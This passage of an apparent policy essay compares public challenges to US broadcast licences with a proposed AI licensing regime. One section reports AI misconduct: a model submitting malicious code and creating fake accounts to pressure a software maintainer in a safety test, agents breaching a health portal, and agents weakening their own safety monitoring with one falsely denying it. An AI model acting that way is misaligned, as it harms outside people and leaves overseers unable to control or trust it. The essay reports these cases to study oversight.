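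The larger weakness is that the station writes the file. A list of programmes shows only what the station claims to have broadcast, and a challenger who doubts the claim still has to find recordings or witnesses. KOKS admitted in 2020 that it had falsely certified its file as complete, which the settlement attributed to carelessness. A complete but misleading file would be harder to challenge than an incomplete one, because it would have no visible gap.

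Employment reports seemed more promising because they contained numbers. Stations had to report the race and sex of their staff, which a challenger could compare with the local workforce. But the figures alone rarely justified a hearing, as the petitioners against WMAL had found, and without a hearing challengers could not obtain the personnel files.

The full D.C. Circuit returned to this problem in *Bilingual Bicultural Coalition on Mass Media, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1978), where it had to decide how thoroughly the FCC must investigate a station's employment record before renewing its licence. Two citizens' groups, the Bilingual Bicultural Coalition and Chinese for Affirmative Action, were appealing against renewals that the FCC had granted despite their complaints about hiring. The court upheld a CBS station's renewal, which Chinese for Affirmative Action had opposed,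 and sent the Bilingual Coalition's case back to the FCC.

The D.C. Circuit did not give challengers a general right to discovery before a hearing. Instead, the FCC had to find some way to investigate substantial allegations of discrimination, then let the challengers respond to what it found. When the court sent some later cases back to the FCC, it quoted the reasoning that this would allow "meaningful participation by petitioners without necessitating potentially burdensome discovery". Judge Spottswood Robinson dissented from part of the court's decision but agreed that if the FCC was unwilling to seek the relevant information itself, it had to give challengers a chance to obtain it.

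This compromise would suit AI better than either extreme, but it depends on the regulator asking good questions and challengers seeing enough of the answers to dispute them.

The FCC sometimes took employment issues to a hearing. In 1994 it ordered one on two Missouri radio stations owned by the Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod, partly to decide whether they had complied with its equal-employment rule. The church argued that, as a religious employer, it was exempt from parts of the rule. In 1998 the D.C. Circuit held the rule's recruitment requirements unconstitutional. So published information can become much less useful to challengers if licensees no longer have the duty it relates to.

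### What courts and other agencies uncovered

RKO General's loss of its Boston television licence is the clearest case of a challenger using another agency's work. RKO belonged to the General Tire & Rubber Company and held television licences in Boston, Los Angeles and New York. Rivals for its licences had been challenging it since 1965, at first mainly over reciprocal trading, in which other firms advertised on RKO's stations in return for business with RKO or General Tire. In June 1974 an administrative judge found that the reciprocal trading had taken place but decided that RKO should keep the Boston licence.

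The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, then began investigating General Tire over questionable payments and false records. In December 1975 Community Broadcasting of Boston, one of the rivals, asked the FCC to reopen the case. It alleged that General Tire had bribed officials, kept secret accounts and misappropriated the funds of foreign companies. RKO answered in January that the charges had "no factual or legal foundation". In February General Tire told its shareholders about the SEC's preliminary findings. RKO did not tell the FCC about them until 14 May, two months after Community had sent the FCC a copy of General Tire's annual filing with the SEC.

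General Tire settled with the SEC and had to review its own operations. In the resulting Special Report, released in July 1977, the company admitted a long list of misconduct and described faults in RKO's financial records. Community could hardly have discovered secret foreign accounts itself, but it followed the SEC's investigation and brought the charges to a second regulator, which RKO would have preferred to leave uninformed.

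The FCC refused to renew all three licences in June 1980. In *RKO General, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1981), the D.C. Circuit rejected most of the FCC's reasons. It objected that the FCC had condemned reciprocal deals from the early 1960s under a standard adopted much later, and had found that RKO knowingly filed false financial reports without holding a hearing on what RKO knew. Even the FCC had not treated General Tire's bribery as sufficient by itself to deny renewal. The court upheld the loss of the Boston licence on one narrow ground, RKO's lack of candour with the FCC while Community was pressing its charges, and sent the other two cases back.

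RKO therefore lost the licence for concealment rather than for most of what the SEC had uncovered. An FCC rule required applicants to report within 30 days any substantial change that might affect a decision. The D.C. Circuit said that a licensee had to volunteer the relevant facts and could not wait, like a defendant in a lawsuit, for its opponent to prove everything. Once Community had filed its petition, RKO could not have doubted that the facts it withheld were relevant.

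A petition can therefore be useful even if the petitioner can't prove the charge. Once the petition has put a question on the record, the licensee's later silence about it can be a violation. A similar rule would be valuable for AI, where the developer usually knows the answer and the petitioner does not. But RKO's silence came to light because the SEC had forced its parent company to write the Special Report. If no other body had obtained the facts, RKO's silence might have gone undetected.

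A civil trial brought out the facts about KDND, a Sacramento radio station owned by Entercom, as the SEC had done in the Boston case. On 12 January 2007 the station held a contest called "Hold Your Wee for a Wii", which offered a games console to whoever could keep drinking water longest without urinating or vomiting. One contestant, Jennifer Strange, went home and died of water intoxication. A jury found Entercom liable and awarded her family $16.5 million. Media Action Center, a campaign group, and its director, Sue Wilson, petitioned against the station's renewal in October 2013. The FCC ordered a hearing in October 2016, almost ten years after the contest.

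The station had broadcast some of the most damaging evidence itself. On earlier programmes, the hosts had talked about a student who died after drinking too much water, and they mentioned "water poisoning" during the contest. A listener with a recording could have shown that the hosts knew of the danger, and a petitioner could have paid a doctor to explain how serious it was.

But the FCC's *Entercom License, LLC, Applications for Renewal of License for Station KDND(FM)* (2016) included evidence that a recording could not have supplied. At the trial, a medical expert had testified that the station raised the risk of death by making contestants drink larger amounts at shorter intervals than it had announced, and that medical help could have saved Strange. Listeners could not have known how Entercom supervised its staff. The FCC also pointed out that nobody had sent the contest to the parent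 company's lawyers for approval, and that no one was clearly responsible for making sure contests followed company policy.

The FCC's order made it possible for challengers to find out more. The Benton Institute's *Even Before Trial, Entercom KDND License Fight Marches On* reported that the judge let Entercom hand over internal documents in two batches, due on 13 January and 10 February 2017. On 3 February, a week before the second deadline, Entercom gave up the licence. Media Action Center's *Victory Entercom Relinquishes KDND* (2017) argued that only the continuing hearing could explain this, because a company that needs to meet limits on station ownership would normally sell a station. The timing makes that plausible, though it is an interested party's inference and the ownership limits may have mattered too. The hearing never took place, and Entercom agreed to reimburse Media Action Center's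 expenses, according to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017).

The evidence against one station also did not count against Entercom's five others in Sacramento. A former station owner asked the FCC to consider the contest in their renewals as well. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2018), the FCC refused because section 309(k) directs it to consider the record of the particular station, although its 2016 order had raised the possibility of systemic problems in Entercom's training and oversight. An AI law that licensed each model separately could have the same defect. A challenger might prove that a developer's monitoring had failed with one model, then find the evidence inadmissible when the developer sought a licence for the next. This is another reason to license the developer rather than each model.

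### How much challengers relied on other people's findings

The RKO and KDND cases both support the sceptical view that a serious challenge usually repeats what a more powerful body has already established. The SEC's settlement forced General Tire to admit misconduct, and the jury had found Entercom liable before the FCC ordered its hearing. Neither challenger could have produced the most important internal facts alone.

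In the KOKS, WSWG and WLBT cases, challengers did not have to wait for a court or another agency to prove their charges, though the FCC eventually sent investigators in all three. The church that challenged WLBT had its own monitoring and years of complaints from viewers. In Astroline, the evidence came from the other side's own filings with the FCC. These few prominent cases are not a fair sample of all petitions, most of which never reached a hearing.

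What the challenger had to prove may predict success better than who found the evidence. Outsiders could often show what a station had done to its audience, but they had much more trouble showing what its managers knew or intended. The residents of Poplar Bluff proved the interference but not the deceit, and the petitioners against WMAL failed in the same way despite their eight sworn statements. KDND seems to be an exception only because its hosts had revealed on air that they knew of the danger.

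A petition that relies on somebody else's findings can still be useful. After Strange's death, her family wrote to the FCC's chairman, and the FCC's staff treated the letter as a complaint. The family withdrew it as part of the settlement of the civil case. The FCC had shown little persistence itself. Media Action Center and the other objectors contributed mainly by keeping the matter before it after the family, who had the strongest grievance, had left.

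### What outsiders can learn about an AI developer

The same sources of evidence exist for AI, but outsiders get much less from them once the subject moves away from released products.

| Subject | What outsiders can test or observe | What developers disclose | What stays inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released models | Answers, refusals and performance on tasks | Summaries of tests before release | Full test records; versions without safeguards; other users' conversations |
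| Training | Very little | General descriptions of methods and data | The data, the training runs and the versions the developer discarded |
| Internal use | Almost nothing | Passages in risk reports | What models do for staff and which systems they can change |
| Monitoring | Whether the product blocks some kinds of misuse | Descriptions of the system; some failures | What the monitors miss and how often |
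| Incidents | Damage to their own systems | Cases the developer publishes | Near misses and incidents no victim noticed |
| Unreleased models | Nothing | Announcements and some risk assessments | Most of what the models can do |

Public access to a released model is in some ways better than a listener's access to a station. The WLBT monitors had one week of programmes and could not ask the station to repeat them. A researcher can put the same request to a chatbot a thousand times, change one word and try again. Outside groups already use this access to measure what models can do, as the ARC Prize Foundation did with its reasoning tests.

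Such tests can fail as evidence for the same reason as the claim about KPQS. A petitioner who reports that a chatbot "often" gave dangerous advice would need to specify the version, date, settings, instructions and number of attempts. Even then, the developer could answer that it had since replaced the model. The petitioner could run the test again, but if the fault had disappeared, the dispute would shift to how it got into the product, which is a matter internal to the developer.

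A station also sends everyone the same signal, whereas each user of a chatbot has a separate conversation. A group of parents might find several cases in which a chatbot encouraged a child to stop eating. They could prove those cases from saved conversations but could not tell how many others there had been, though the developer might be able to count them.

The safety frameworks and model reports that state laws require are the closest equivalent to a public file. Developers write these too, but a petitioner can at least compare the promises in them with the developer's conduct. California's incident reports would often be more useful, but developers send them to the state rather than to the public.

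### Three disclosures from 2026

In October 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed in the report that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developer did not intend. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

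A well-qualified petitioner could have produced part of this from the public version of the report. Somebody who understands the tests can argue, without seeing every result, that they would miss a certain kind of problem. But METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Monitoring is the subject on which the developer's own account is hardest to check, and a petitioner who relied on the public version would have judged it too generously.

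The review would still have been hard to use as evidence for refusing a licence, because METR thought the risk was probably low. If the developer carried the burden of proof, a petitioner could have used the review to argue that Anthropic had not shown enough to justify renewal. But if the petitioner had to show that the models were dangerous, METR's conclusion would have helped Anthropic.

In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no harm resulted. Its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to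 the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. When asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The maintainer could have testified under oath to part of this, having received the code and the messages from the fake accounts. Connecting them to a particular model would have been much harder, and the maintainer could not have known that they came from an official test. No member of the public could have run the replays, because the institute had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, which ordinary customers can't normally do. A citizens' group that let an AI agent attack a stranger's project to gather evidence might also end up in court.

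Anthropic would also have had a reasonable answer to a petition based on the incident, because the test did not reproduce the conditions in which customers use its products. The institute found that newer Claude models attacked less, but their output also stated more often that they were being tested. The models may have become safer or better at recognising a test. A petitioner could raise the second possibility from the published account, but investigating it would require much deeper access.

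OpenAI provided a third kind of disclosure by publishing its own failures. By 16 October 2026 it had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The breach happened in June, but nobody told the Australian government until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

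The portal's operators might in principle have found traces of the intrusion in their records, as Tri-County did. But if OpenAI had held a licence up for renewal in August, the affected country's government could have missed the chance to object because it did not yet know about the breach. Patients would have been even less likely to find out.

Four days later OpenAI described two more recent cases that no outsider could have observed. In both, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

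Once OpenAI had published them, though, a petitioner could have used them as Community used General Tire's filings. They might even have met the FCC's test for a hearing. OpenAI would have admitted that its agents weakened a safeguard and that it could not fully explain why. That leaves a factual question that clearly matters in judging whether the company can control its systems. OpenAI could reply that it had found and fixed the problem. The regulator would then have to decide whether the fix was enough when nobody fully understood the cause.

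Counting such admissions is a poor way to compare developers. OpenAI's nineteen published cases may mean that its agents are worse than its competitors', or that it looks harder for problems and is more willing to report them. If petitions relied mostly on voluntary disclosure, the most open developers would attract the most challenges, and the others would learn to publish less. General Tire, by contrast, wrote its Special Report because the SEC's settlement required it.

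### Whether it is enough to raise a question

METR relied partly on material that Anthropic had withheld from the public, the UK institute ran the model without its normal safeguards, and OpenAI was writing about itself. A sceptic might conclude that a regulator with similar access could act on such findings without a petition. On this view, citizens' groups would spend scarce money repeating what experts had already told the regulator, and the developer's lawyers would argue that the groups had misunderstood it.

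The best reply is that a petitioner does not have to know the answer. Smith and Hillis could not measure the power of the KOKS transmitter, but they gave the FCC good reason to send someone who could. *Bilingual Bicultural Coalition* put the duty to investigate on the agency for the same reason. On this view, a hospital that finds an unexplained intrusion, or a teacher with a file of alarming conversations, only has to produce specific facts that the developer's account does not explain, and the expert regulator should then investigate.

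That reply is convincing for harm that reaches someone outside the company. Developers and regulators cannot watch every place where people use a model, and the people it affects may notice a problem that laboratory tests miss. Those people can also check a developer's claim to have fixed it, as the residents of Poplar Bluff did with their notarised statements. Those statements are perhaps the best argument for public challenge in the broadcast record, because without them the FCC might well have believed that 90 homes had perfect reception.

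The petition model is much weaker for training, internal use and unreleased models. A petitioner needs some sign that something has gone wrong in order to raise a useful question, and the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring left no sign that the public could see. A petitioner could ask whether any such thing had happened, but the FCC would dismiss a petition that offered only a suspicion. A regulator could ask every developer that question at renewal without waiting for a petition, with a serious penalty for a false or incomplete answer.

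The reply also assumes that the regulator will investigate promptly. The FCC took about two and a half years to order a hearing on KOKS, and it ordered one on KDND three years after Media Action Center's petition. It took three and a half years to act on Community's request to reopen the RKO case. Any of these delays would outlast a one-year AI licence.

Public petitioners could therefore be a useful check on released products and on a developer's public promises. They would be a poor main safeguard against dangers that develop inside the company, which include some of the worst, but they could still use findings by people with better access. Once METR had published its review, for example, a citizens' group could have cited it in a petition, and a regulator that wanted to renew Anthropic's licence would have had to explain why it considered the company's monitoring good enough. That would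 be better than a review that officials are free to ignore, but it would depend on METR having seen the withheld examples.

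## How challenges ended: denials, dismissals and settlements

Few challenges ended with a station losing its licence. The regulator rejected most objections on the written filings alone, and some of the others ended in settlements, with the challenger withdrawing in return for jobs, programmes or occasionally money. If an AI regulator adopted the petition to deny, challengers and AI developers would bargain too, probably more than challengers and broadcasters did.

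### How often anyone objected

The fullest count comes from GAO's 1979 study of broadcast regulation. GAO found that the FCC's Renewal and Transfer Division, which dealt with most objections, had handled 456 petitions and informal objections against 945 commercial stations between January 1967 and early November 1977.

| Year | Petitions and informal objections | Commercial stations |
|---|---|---|
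| 1967–69 | 9 | 9 |
| 1970 | 30 | 40 |
| 1971 | 67 | 99 |
| 1972 | 79 | 156 |
| 1973 | 43 | 70 |
| 1974 | 86 | 126 |
| 1975 | 39 | 70 |
| 1976 | 35 | 245 |
| 1977 (to 3 November) | 68 | 130 |

Viewers won the right to petition in 1966, but few used it until 1970. In 1976, the average filing named seven stations. The most common complaint was about employment.

It seems that at least 95% of renewals met no objection from the public. If the FCC handled 2,700 renewals a year, the rate in the Office of Telecommunications Policy's 1973 figures, it would have handled about 29,000 in the period GAO studied, and the 945 stations that drew objections would be 3.2% of them. The share is 4.4% without the years before 1970, when there were few objections. These estimates are rough because the number of applications varied from year to year and the two sets of figures cover different things. GAO counted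 only commercial stations, and some of the objections may have been to sales, because the division it studied also handled licence transfers. But the office's figures for fiscal year 1972 give a similar share of 3.4%, with petitions against 108 stations and 3,148 renewal applications.

Television stations attracted far more opposition than radio stations. In GAO's survey, 23.3% of television managers said their station had faced a petition at some renewal, compared with 5.2% of radio managers. Frontier AI developers are fewer and better known than television stations, so opponents would probably challenge each one at every renewal.

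An official gave GAO an estimate that about 90% of alleged violations ended without a hearing, because the FCC dismissed them or the challenger withdrew them. The estimate is for allegations, not petitions. Most petitions made several allegations, so a challenger could lose four and still get a hearing on the fifth. A challenger that withdrew might also have got what it wanted from the station.

Hearings were rare. In fiscal years 1962 to 1973, the FCC sent 166 of 33,356 renewal applications to a hearing, or about one in 200 (the 1973 figures are estimates). The share was 0.54% in 1962, before viewers could petition, and 0.64% in 1972, when challengers filed 68 petitions, so public petitions made little difference to a station's chance of a hearing.

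### How often stations lost their licences

The Office of Telecommunications Policy's briefing book includes an FCC list of 84 licences that the agency revoked or refused to renew between 1934 and 1972. Some owners were still contesting the decisions in court, and the FCC later allowed a few others to transfer their licences. Nearly half the entries mention misrepresentation. Many of the rest concern technical violations, secret changes of control, or owners who had abandoned their stations or never turned up to defend them. Complaints about what a station broadcast are uncommon. The list leaves out WLBT, whose renewal a court had overturned.

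GAO counted 31 revocations and 77 refusals of commercial licences from 1934 to the late 1970s. Stations lost about two licences a year up to 1972, but 25 in the three fiscal years 1975 to 1977. Public petitions may have contributed to the increase, though GAO did not report how many of the losses began with one. Even in those three years, the FCC refused only 23 of roughly 9,000 renewals, or about one in 400. It more often imposed a fine (360 times) or a short-term renewal (36 times).

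WXUR, a station near Philadelphia owned by a seminary that the preacher Carl McIntire led, did lose its licence after a public challenge. In 1966, nineteen labour, church and civic groups petitioned against its renewal. They accused it of breaking the rules on personal attacks and of misleading the FCC when the seminary bought the station. A hearing examiner found for the station in 1968, but the commissioners overruled him in 1970. The D.C. Circuit upheld their decision by two votes to one in September 1972, six years after the groups filed their petition. McIntire wrote to President Nixon that the case had cost more than $200,000 and that his supporters could not afford to take it to the Supreme Court.

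Competing applicants did even worse than citizens' groups. By 1979 the only incumbent to have lost its licence to one at renewal was WHDH-TV in Boston, owned by the Herald-Traveler newspaper, and its case was unusual. WHDH had won its channel in 1957, but a court ordered the FCC to reconsider because of alleged private contacts between one of the company's principals and the FCC's chairman. The station then operated on temporary authority until 1962, when it received a licence for only four months. In January 1969 the FCC gave the channel to a rival by a vote of three to one, with three commissioners not taking part. The FCC refused to reconsider that decision, calling the circumstances unique. WHDH left the air in March 1972, and the newspaper closed.

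### KHJ, WPIX and the cost of a contest

Two other challenges to large television stations show how rivals usually fared. In November 1965, Fidelity Television applied for the channel used by KHJ-TV, RKO General's Los Angeles station. The FCC ordered a hearing in June 1966, and in August 1969 the examiner recommended giving the channel to Fidelity. The commissioners heard oral argument in October 1971 but had still not decided by early 1973, more than seven years after Fidelity applied. RKO eventually won the comparison with Fidelity.

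RKO's misconduct elsewhere later put the licence in doubt again, and the dispute lasted until 1988, when the FCC approved a settlement. Disney bought the station for $324 million. RKO received roughly two-thirds of that, and Fidelity, which had applied for the licence 23 years earlier but had never run the station, received about a third, or about $100 million.

Forum Communications, led by the public-relations executive Lawrence Grossman, applied for WPIX's channel in New York in 1969. WPIX belonged to the owner of the Daily News. Martin Mayer, a journalist who wrote a TV Guide series on licence challenges, reported that by early 1973 the hearing had produced 15,000 pages of testimony from 53 witnesses and 10,000 pages of exhibits. Forum had spent $300,000, and WPIX had probably spent more than $1 million.

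The delay was harder on Forum than on WPIX, which went on broadcasting and selling advertisements. Forum had to update its interviews with community leaders as they grew out of date, and submit a new budget because inflation had made the old one too low. When its plan to put its antenna on the World Trade Center became doubtful, its opponents argued that the FCC should reject the whole application for failing to specify a site. WPIX appears to be the unnamed New York station in GAO's example of a split vote. The commissioners renewed that station's licence by four votes to three in June 1978, despite finding 30 instances of misleadingly presented news, such as old film passed off as current and ordinary film labelled "via satellite".

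These contests also took a lot of the FCC's time. In 1978 its Hearing Division spent an average of 169 staff days on each case with competing applicants and 37 on each case without them. Those averages are for new licences and major changes to stations. Renewal contests may have taken longer, since the incumbent's whole record was in dispute.

Petitions to deny were cheaper to file than competing applications, but a hearing could still ruin a small station. GAO cited press reports from 1975 that broadcasters had spent between $100,000 and $1.5 million (about $9 million in 2026 money) defending their licences before the FCC or in court. A station could therefore have good reason to settle even with a challenger who was very likely to lose.

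### What stations gave to avoid a fight

When San Francisco's television licences came up for renewal in 1971, ABC wanted to avoid a challenge to its station, KGO-TV. Mayer reported that the general manager, Don Curran, and his staff spent more than half their time in meetings with community groups, often four or five nights a week. The groups included Chinese, Japanese, Filipino, Black and American Indian organisations, the National Organization for Women, Friends of the Earth, and a committee on children's television. KGO made written or unspoken agreements with them about hiring and programmes. It broadcast an hour-long film in Cantonese and gave members of the public one-minute slots in prime time. Curran found the process exhausting, but said the people he hired for the newsroom brought in good stories from their communities.

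ABC and NBC also signed agreements with a Black group in New York, promising among other things to train and promote Black executives. CBS chose to fight because it was confident in its record. Its broadcast president, Jack Schneider, argued that outsiders should not tell him how to run his business and that such coalitions broke up as soon as they won. But CBS's New York station did sign an agreement with a group that wanted more news about New Jersey.

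The largest concessions came from companies that were buying stations. In 1971 Capital Cities Broadcasting wanted quick approval for its purchase of stations in Philadelphia, New Haven and Fresno. To get local coalitions to withdraw their petitions, it promised to hire minority staff for on-air and executive jobs and set aside $1 million over three years for programmes that minority advisory councils would suggest and approve. The following year the publisher McGraw-Hill made a similar deal with a coalition over five stations it had agreed to buy from Time-Life. It gave up one of them, accepted hiring quotas, and promised a series of programmes, including 18 on Spanish-speaking Americans. McGraw-Hill had already won before the FCC, but the coalition's appeal had automatically held up the sale, and twenty months after signing the contract the company still did not have the stations.

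These buyers conceded so much because they could not complete their purchases while a petition was pending. A station seeking renewal could keep broadcasting while the FCC considered a petition, and its main worry was the cost of a hearing. A buyer could lose the whole deal if economic conditions changed before the FCC and the courts had finished. How much a company conceded seems to have depended less on the strength of the challenger's case than on what the company could not do until the case was over.

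Formal agreements were uncommon across the industry. In April 1978 GAO sent questionnaires to the managers of 675 randomly chosen commercial stations and received 527 usable replies. Only 24 of the managers, 17 in television and 7 in radio, had made a formal agreement with a citizens' group. Fourteen of the 24 said the agreement was definitely or probably necessary to avoid or resolve a petition, six said it was not, and three were unsure. Television managers were much more likely to consider the agreement necessary (12 of the 16 who answered) than radio managers (two of seven).

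GAO deliberately surveyed a much larger share of television stations than of radio stations, so the 24 cannot be scaled up directly. It estimated that between 37 and 82 commercial television stations and between 44 and 268 radio stations had made at least one agreement. It asked only about formal agreements, so it would have missed unspoken ones like KGO's.

For television, though, the survey suggests that the main practical effect of petitions was to bring stations to bargain. About 47 of the managers had faced a petition, and 17 had made an agreement. The FCC rarely held hearings and refused renewals even less often, so a petitioner was more likely to get something from the station than from the FCC.

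### Public benefits and private demands

Some agreements helped people who had nothing to do with the challenge. In an agreement the FCC reviewed in 1977, a broadcaster that owned a television station and a newspaper in the same area promised to end this joint ownership within four years. The citizens' group then supported renewal, and the FCC cancelled a hearing on the issue. The public got more diverse ownership without years of litigation. McGraw-Hill's decision to give up a station was also in line with an FCC policy against one company buying too many stations in the largest cities, although the petitioners had no stake in that issue.

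Hiring also seems to have improved. Jane Goodman, who travelled widely doing field work for the United Church of Christ, told Mayer that over a few years she had seen a big change in the number of women and members of minorities on television. She was not a neutral witness, and the civil rights movement and employment law were also pushing stations to change their hiring. But the agreements at least named particular jobs and quotas, which the FCC's own policies did not.

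The programmes were less successful. Capital Cities' council in Fresno produced hours of public-affairs broadcasts. The New Haven council insisted on making its own programmes and finished only one, an attack on the local police. The Philadelphia council completed a documentary attacking the mayor but withdrew it before broadcast. The manager of the Philadelphia station thought the main benefit was that his staff had got to know minority community leaders, which helped the staff make better programmes of their own.

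Other demands mainly benefited the people making them. Mayer reported that one man offered the television stations in a fairly large Midwestern city a guarantee, for $1,000 a month from each, that no Black group would petition against them. Another group suggested that a station could avoid a challenge by financing a season of plays. In the San Francisco area, the head of a small coalition held up the sale of a radio station until the buyer created a separate board and let the coalition nominate three of its seven members. He also got to nominate two staff members himself.

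Many agreements were harder to classify. The 1977 deal that ended the joint ownership of a newspaper and a television station also set up a scholarship fund to train women in broadcasting and provided money for a nonprofit service to distribute information about women. GAO accepted that these provisions might do some good, but pointed out that the FCC could not have imposed or enforced them. An FCC official told GAO that groups quite often petitioned on one issue, such as a poor survey of community needs, to get something else, such as a particular type of programme. The public record of a petition therefore might not show what the dispute was really about.

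### Limits on agreements and payments

The FCC became concerned that stations were bargaining away their responsibilities. In a 1973 case, a broadcaster promised to hire a member of a minority whenever a full-time job opened, to give a fixed share of its local programmes to the problems of one racial minority, and to broadcast a set amount of state and local news. The group that had filed a petition to deny asked to withdraw it, but the FCC declined to act on the request because the station might have been giving up control that the law required it to keep.

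The Federal Communications Commission adopted a general policy in 1975. A station could negotiate with citizens' groups but did not have to, and it could not give away its responsibility for what it broadcast. A serious breach would raise doubts about the station's fitness to hold a licence. Most agreements satisfied the policy by including a clause that gave the station the final decision on programmes.

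The policy did little to expose private deals. The parties did not have to send their agreement to the FCC, which reviewed it only on request or when it formed part of a renewal application. Oral agreements remained legal, and the FCC did not try to find out about them. In 1977 the National Association of Broadcasters asked that petitioners disclose more, including the membership, officers and funding of every group they claimed to represent. The FCC had not made a final decision by the time of GAO's study. GAO wanted to let the public petition at any time, and thought agreements were too rare to need further restrictions.

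The FCC eventually restricted payments to challengers. Since 1989 a challenger who withdraws a petition against a renewal has had to get the FCC's approval and disclose the terms, including any oral ones. The challenger may receive no more than its "legitimate and prudent" expenses and must itemise them. If the station promises better programmes or hiring practices, the challenger may not charge for carrying them out. The rules also prohibit payment for dropping a threat to file. The man who wanted $1,000 a month would plainly break these rules, but a station could still promise more local news. In 1989 the FCC also barred payments to competing applicants that withdrew before the judge's initial decision, and limited those that withdrew later to their expenses.

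These are good rules, but they give a citizens' group that has run out of money a reason to accept a weak settlement. The group can recover its costs if it settles with the station, as Media Action Center did after Entercom gave up KDND's licence, but it has no similar right if it continues its challenge and wins. The licensee also has a say in whether the group is reimbursed.

### Whether the threat changed conduct

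Challenges that rarely succeed might still be useful if the threat of one made stations behave better. GAO's survey, the best evidence on this, suggests the threat had little effect on most stations. Most managers felt little or no pressure from possible rivals, and fewer than 15% reported a substantial or very large influence on their programmes, hiring or study of local needs.

GAO asked separately about petitions to deny, but its discussion of licensing relied on the answers about rivals. Petitions may well have had more effect, since 23.3% of television managers had faced one, while only 2% had ever faced a rival at renewal.

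Managers might also have been reluctant to admit that they served the public out of fear. About four in five told GAO that they would broadcast just as much news and public affairs programming if the FCC stopped requiring it. Some were probably right, but people tend to give answers that flatter themselves to such questions.

The managers' view of the risk is more believable. When asked about their chance of losing the licence at each renewal, 59.9% of television managers and 69.5% of radio managers said they had little or none. Buyers seemed to agree. GAO noted that stations sold for far more than their equipment and other assets were worth, which would have made little sense if the new owner had expected to lose the licence in three years.

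An actual challenge seems to have affected stations more than the remote possibility of one. WMAL properly surveyed its community only after the petition against it. Mayer found that WPIX became much livelier after Forum applied for its channel, and Grossman joked that his group deserved an Emmy for it. The Office of Telecommunications Policy, which wanted to protect incumbents from such contests, accepted that competition had probably improved the station's performance. But WPIX may have been so poor that it would have had to improve anyway.

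The threat also depended on how easily a challenger could get a hearing. After the D.C. Circuit ruled against the WMAL petitioners in 1972, the FCC had more freedom to refuse hearings. Mayer concluded that dozens of other groups had lost bargaining power as a result, though their own complaints had not changed. If an AI regulator almost never ordered hearings, developers would soon learn to ignore petitions.

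### Rivals with something to gain

Rivals responded quickly when FCC and court decisions changed their chances of winning a licence, though the number of applications was small. According to the FCC's figures, they filed no more than four competing applications a year from fiscal year 1962 to 1967. They filed 12 in 1969, the year WHDH lost its channel, and another 12 in 1970. The FCC then announced its policy of protecting incumbents with a good record, and rivals filed only one application in 1971. A court struck down that policy in June 1971, and rivals filed nine the following year.

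The possible reward explains why anybody tried. A group in Philadelphia that wanted to take WCAU-TV from CBS budgeted $300,000 for the contest and kept another $100,000 in reserve. Mayer thought the station would sell for about $60 million. At that price, a chance of success better than one in 150 would justify spending the full $400,000, ignoring the cost of equipment and the years of delay. A public-spirited group with the same budget could not expect that return.

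Companies could also use petitions to deny for commercial purposes. Frontier Broadcasting owned the only television station in Cheyenne, Wyoming, as well as the only full-time AM radio station, the cable system and the newspaper. A business group that wanted to run its own cable system petitioned against the renewal of the television licence to weaken Frontier's competitive position. The group's motive was selfish, but the Justice Department was worried about the same concentration of ownership and also asked for a hearing. The FCC ordered one in 1970, and Frontier later offered to sell the television station. If the FCC had rejected the petition because of the group's motive, it would have dismissed a good argument about concentrated ownership.

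Petitions against new stations raised a different problem, because an existing broadcaster could use one to keep a competitor off the air. GAO's *Federal Communications Commission Can Further Improve Its Licensing Activities* (1983) suggested that if Congress found the market competitive enough, it should stop the FCC from accepting petitions that alleged economic injury to existing licensees. Congress did not act on the suggestion. An established AI developer likewise should not be able to oppose a newcomer's first licence on the ground that it would lose customers, but a claim that the newcomer had left its model easy to steal would deserve a hearing whoever made it.

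### How developers, rivals and advocacy groups would bargain

Delay and discovery would worry a large AI developer much more than legal fees. The $1.5 million that a broadcaster might spend on a hearing in the 1970s would be trivial to it, even after inflation. But if the developer had to hold back a new model until the regulator had dealt with any petitions, it would be in the same position as McGraw-Hill, which had signed a contract but could not yet benefit from it.

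Suppose each day of delay would cost Halden, the invented developer, $10 million, and a petition has a one-in-ten chance of causing a 30-day hearing. The expected cost of the petition is then $30 million, even if Halden is certain to win in the end. Halden would save money, on average, by settling for anything less. This is so whether or not the complaint is true, so a baseless petition filed at the right moment could bring a larger settlement than a serious one filed against an old product. A short deadline for the regulator or a high standard for ordering a hearing would reduce the amount Halden would be willing to pay, though the high standard would also defeat some honest petitioners.

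A ban on payments above the petitioner's expenses would stop the crudest deals. But a developer could also offer free computing power, early access to models, research grants or a seat on an advisory board. For an academic group or a small company, computing power may be worth as much as cash. A law would have to treat such benefits as payments when they went to the petitioner, while allowing changes that protected everybody, such as a repaired safeguard or an extra outside test.

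Rival developers would be the most sophisticated bargainers. One might petition over a weak safety test, then drop the petition in return for a cheap licence to the developer's technology. Large developers might instead reach an understanding not to challenge one another, since each would face its own renewal within the year. That would be harder to detect than a payment, because there would be no petition to withdraw and no agreement to file. A regulator should be suspicious if it receives many petitions from citizens' groups but none from the companies best able to judge a safety test.

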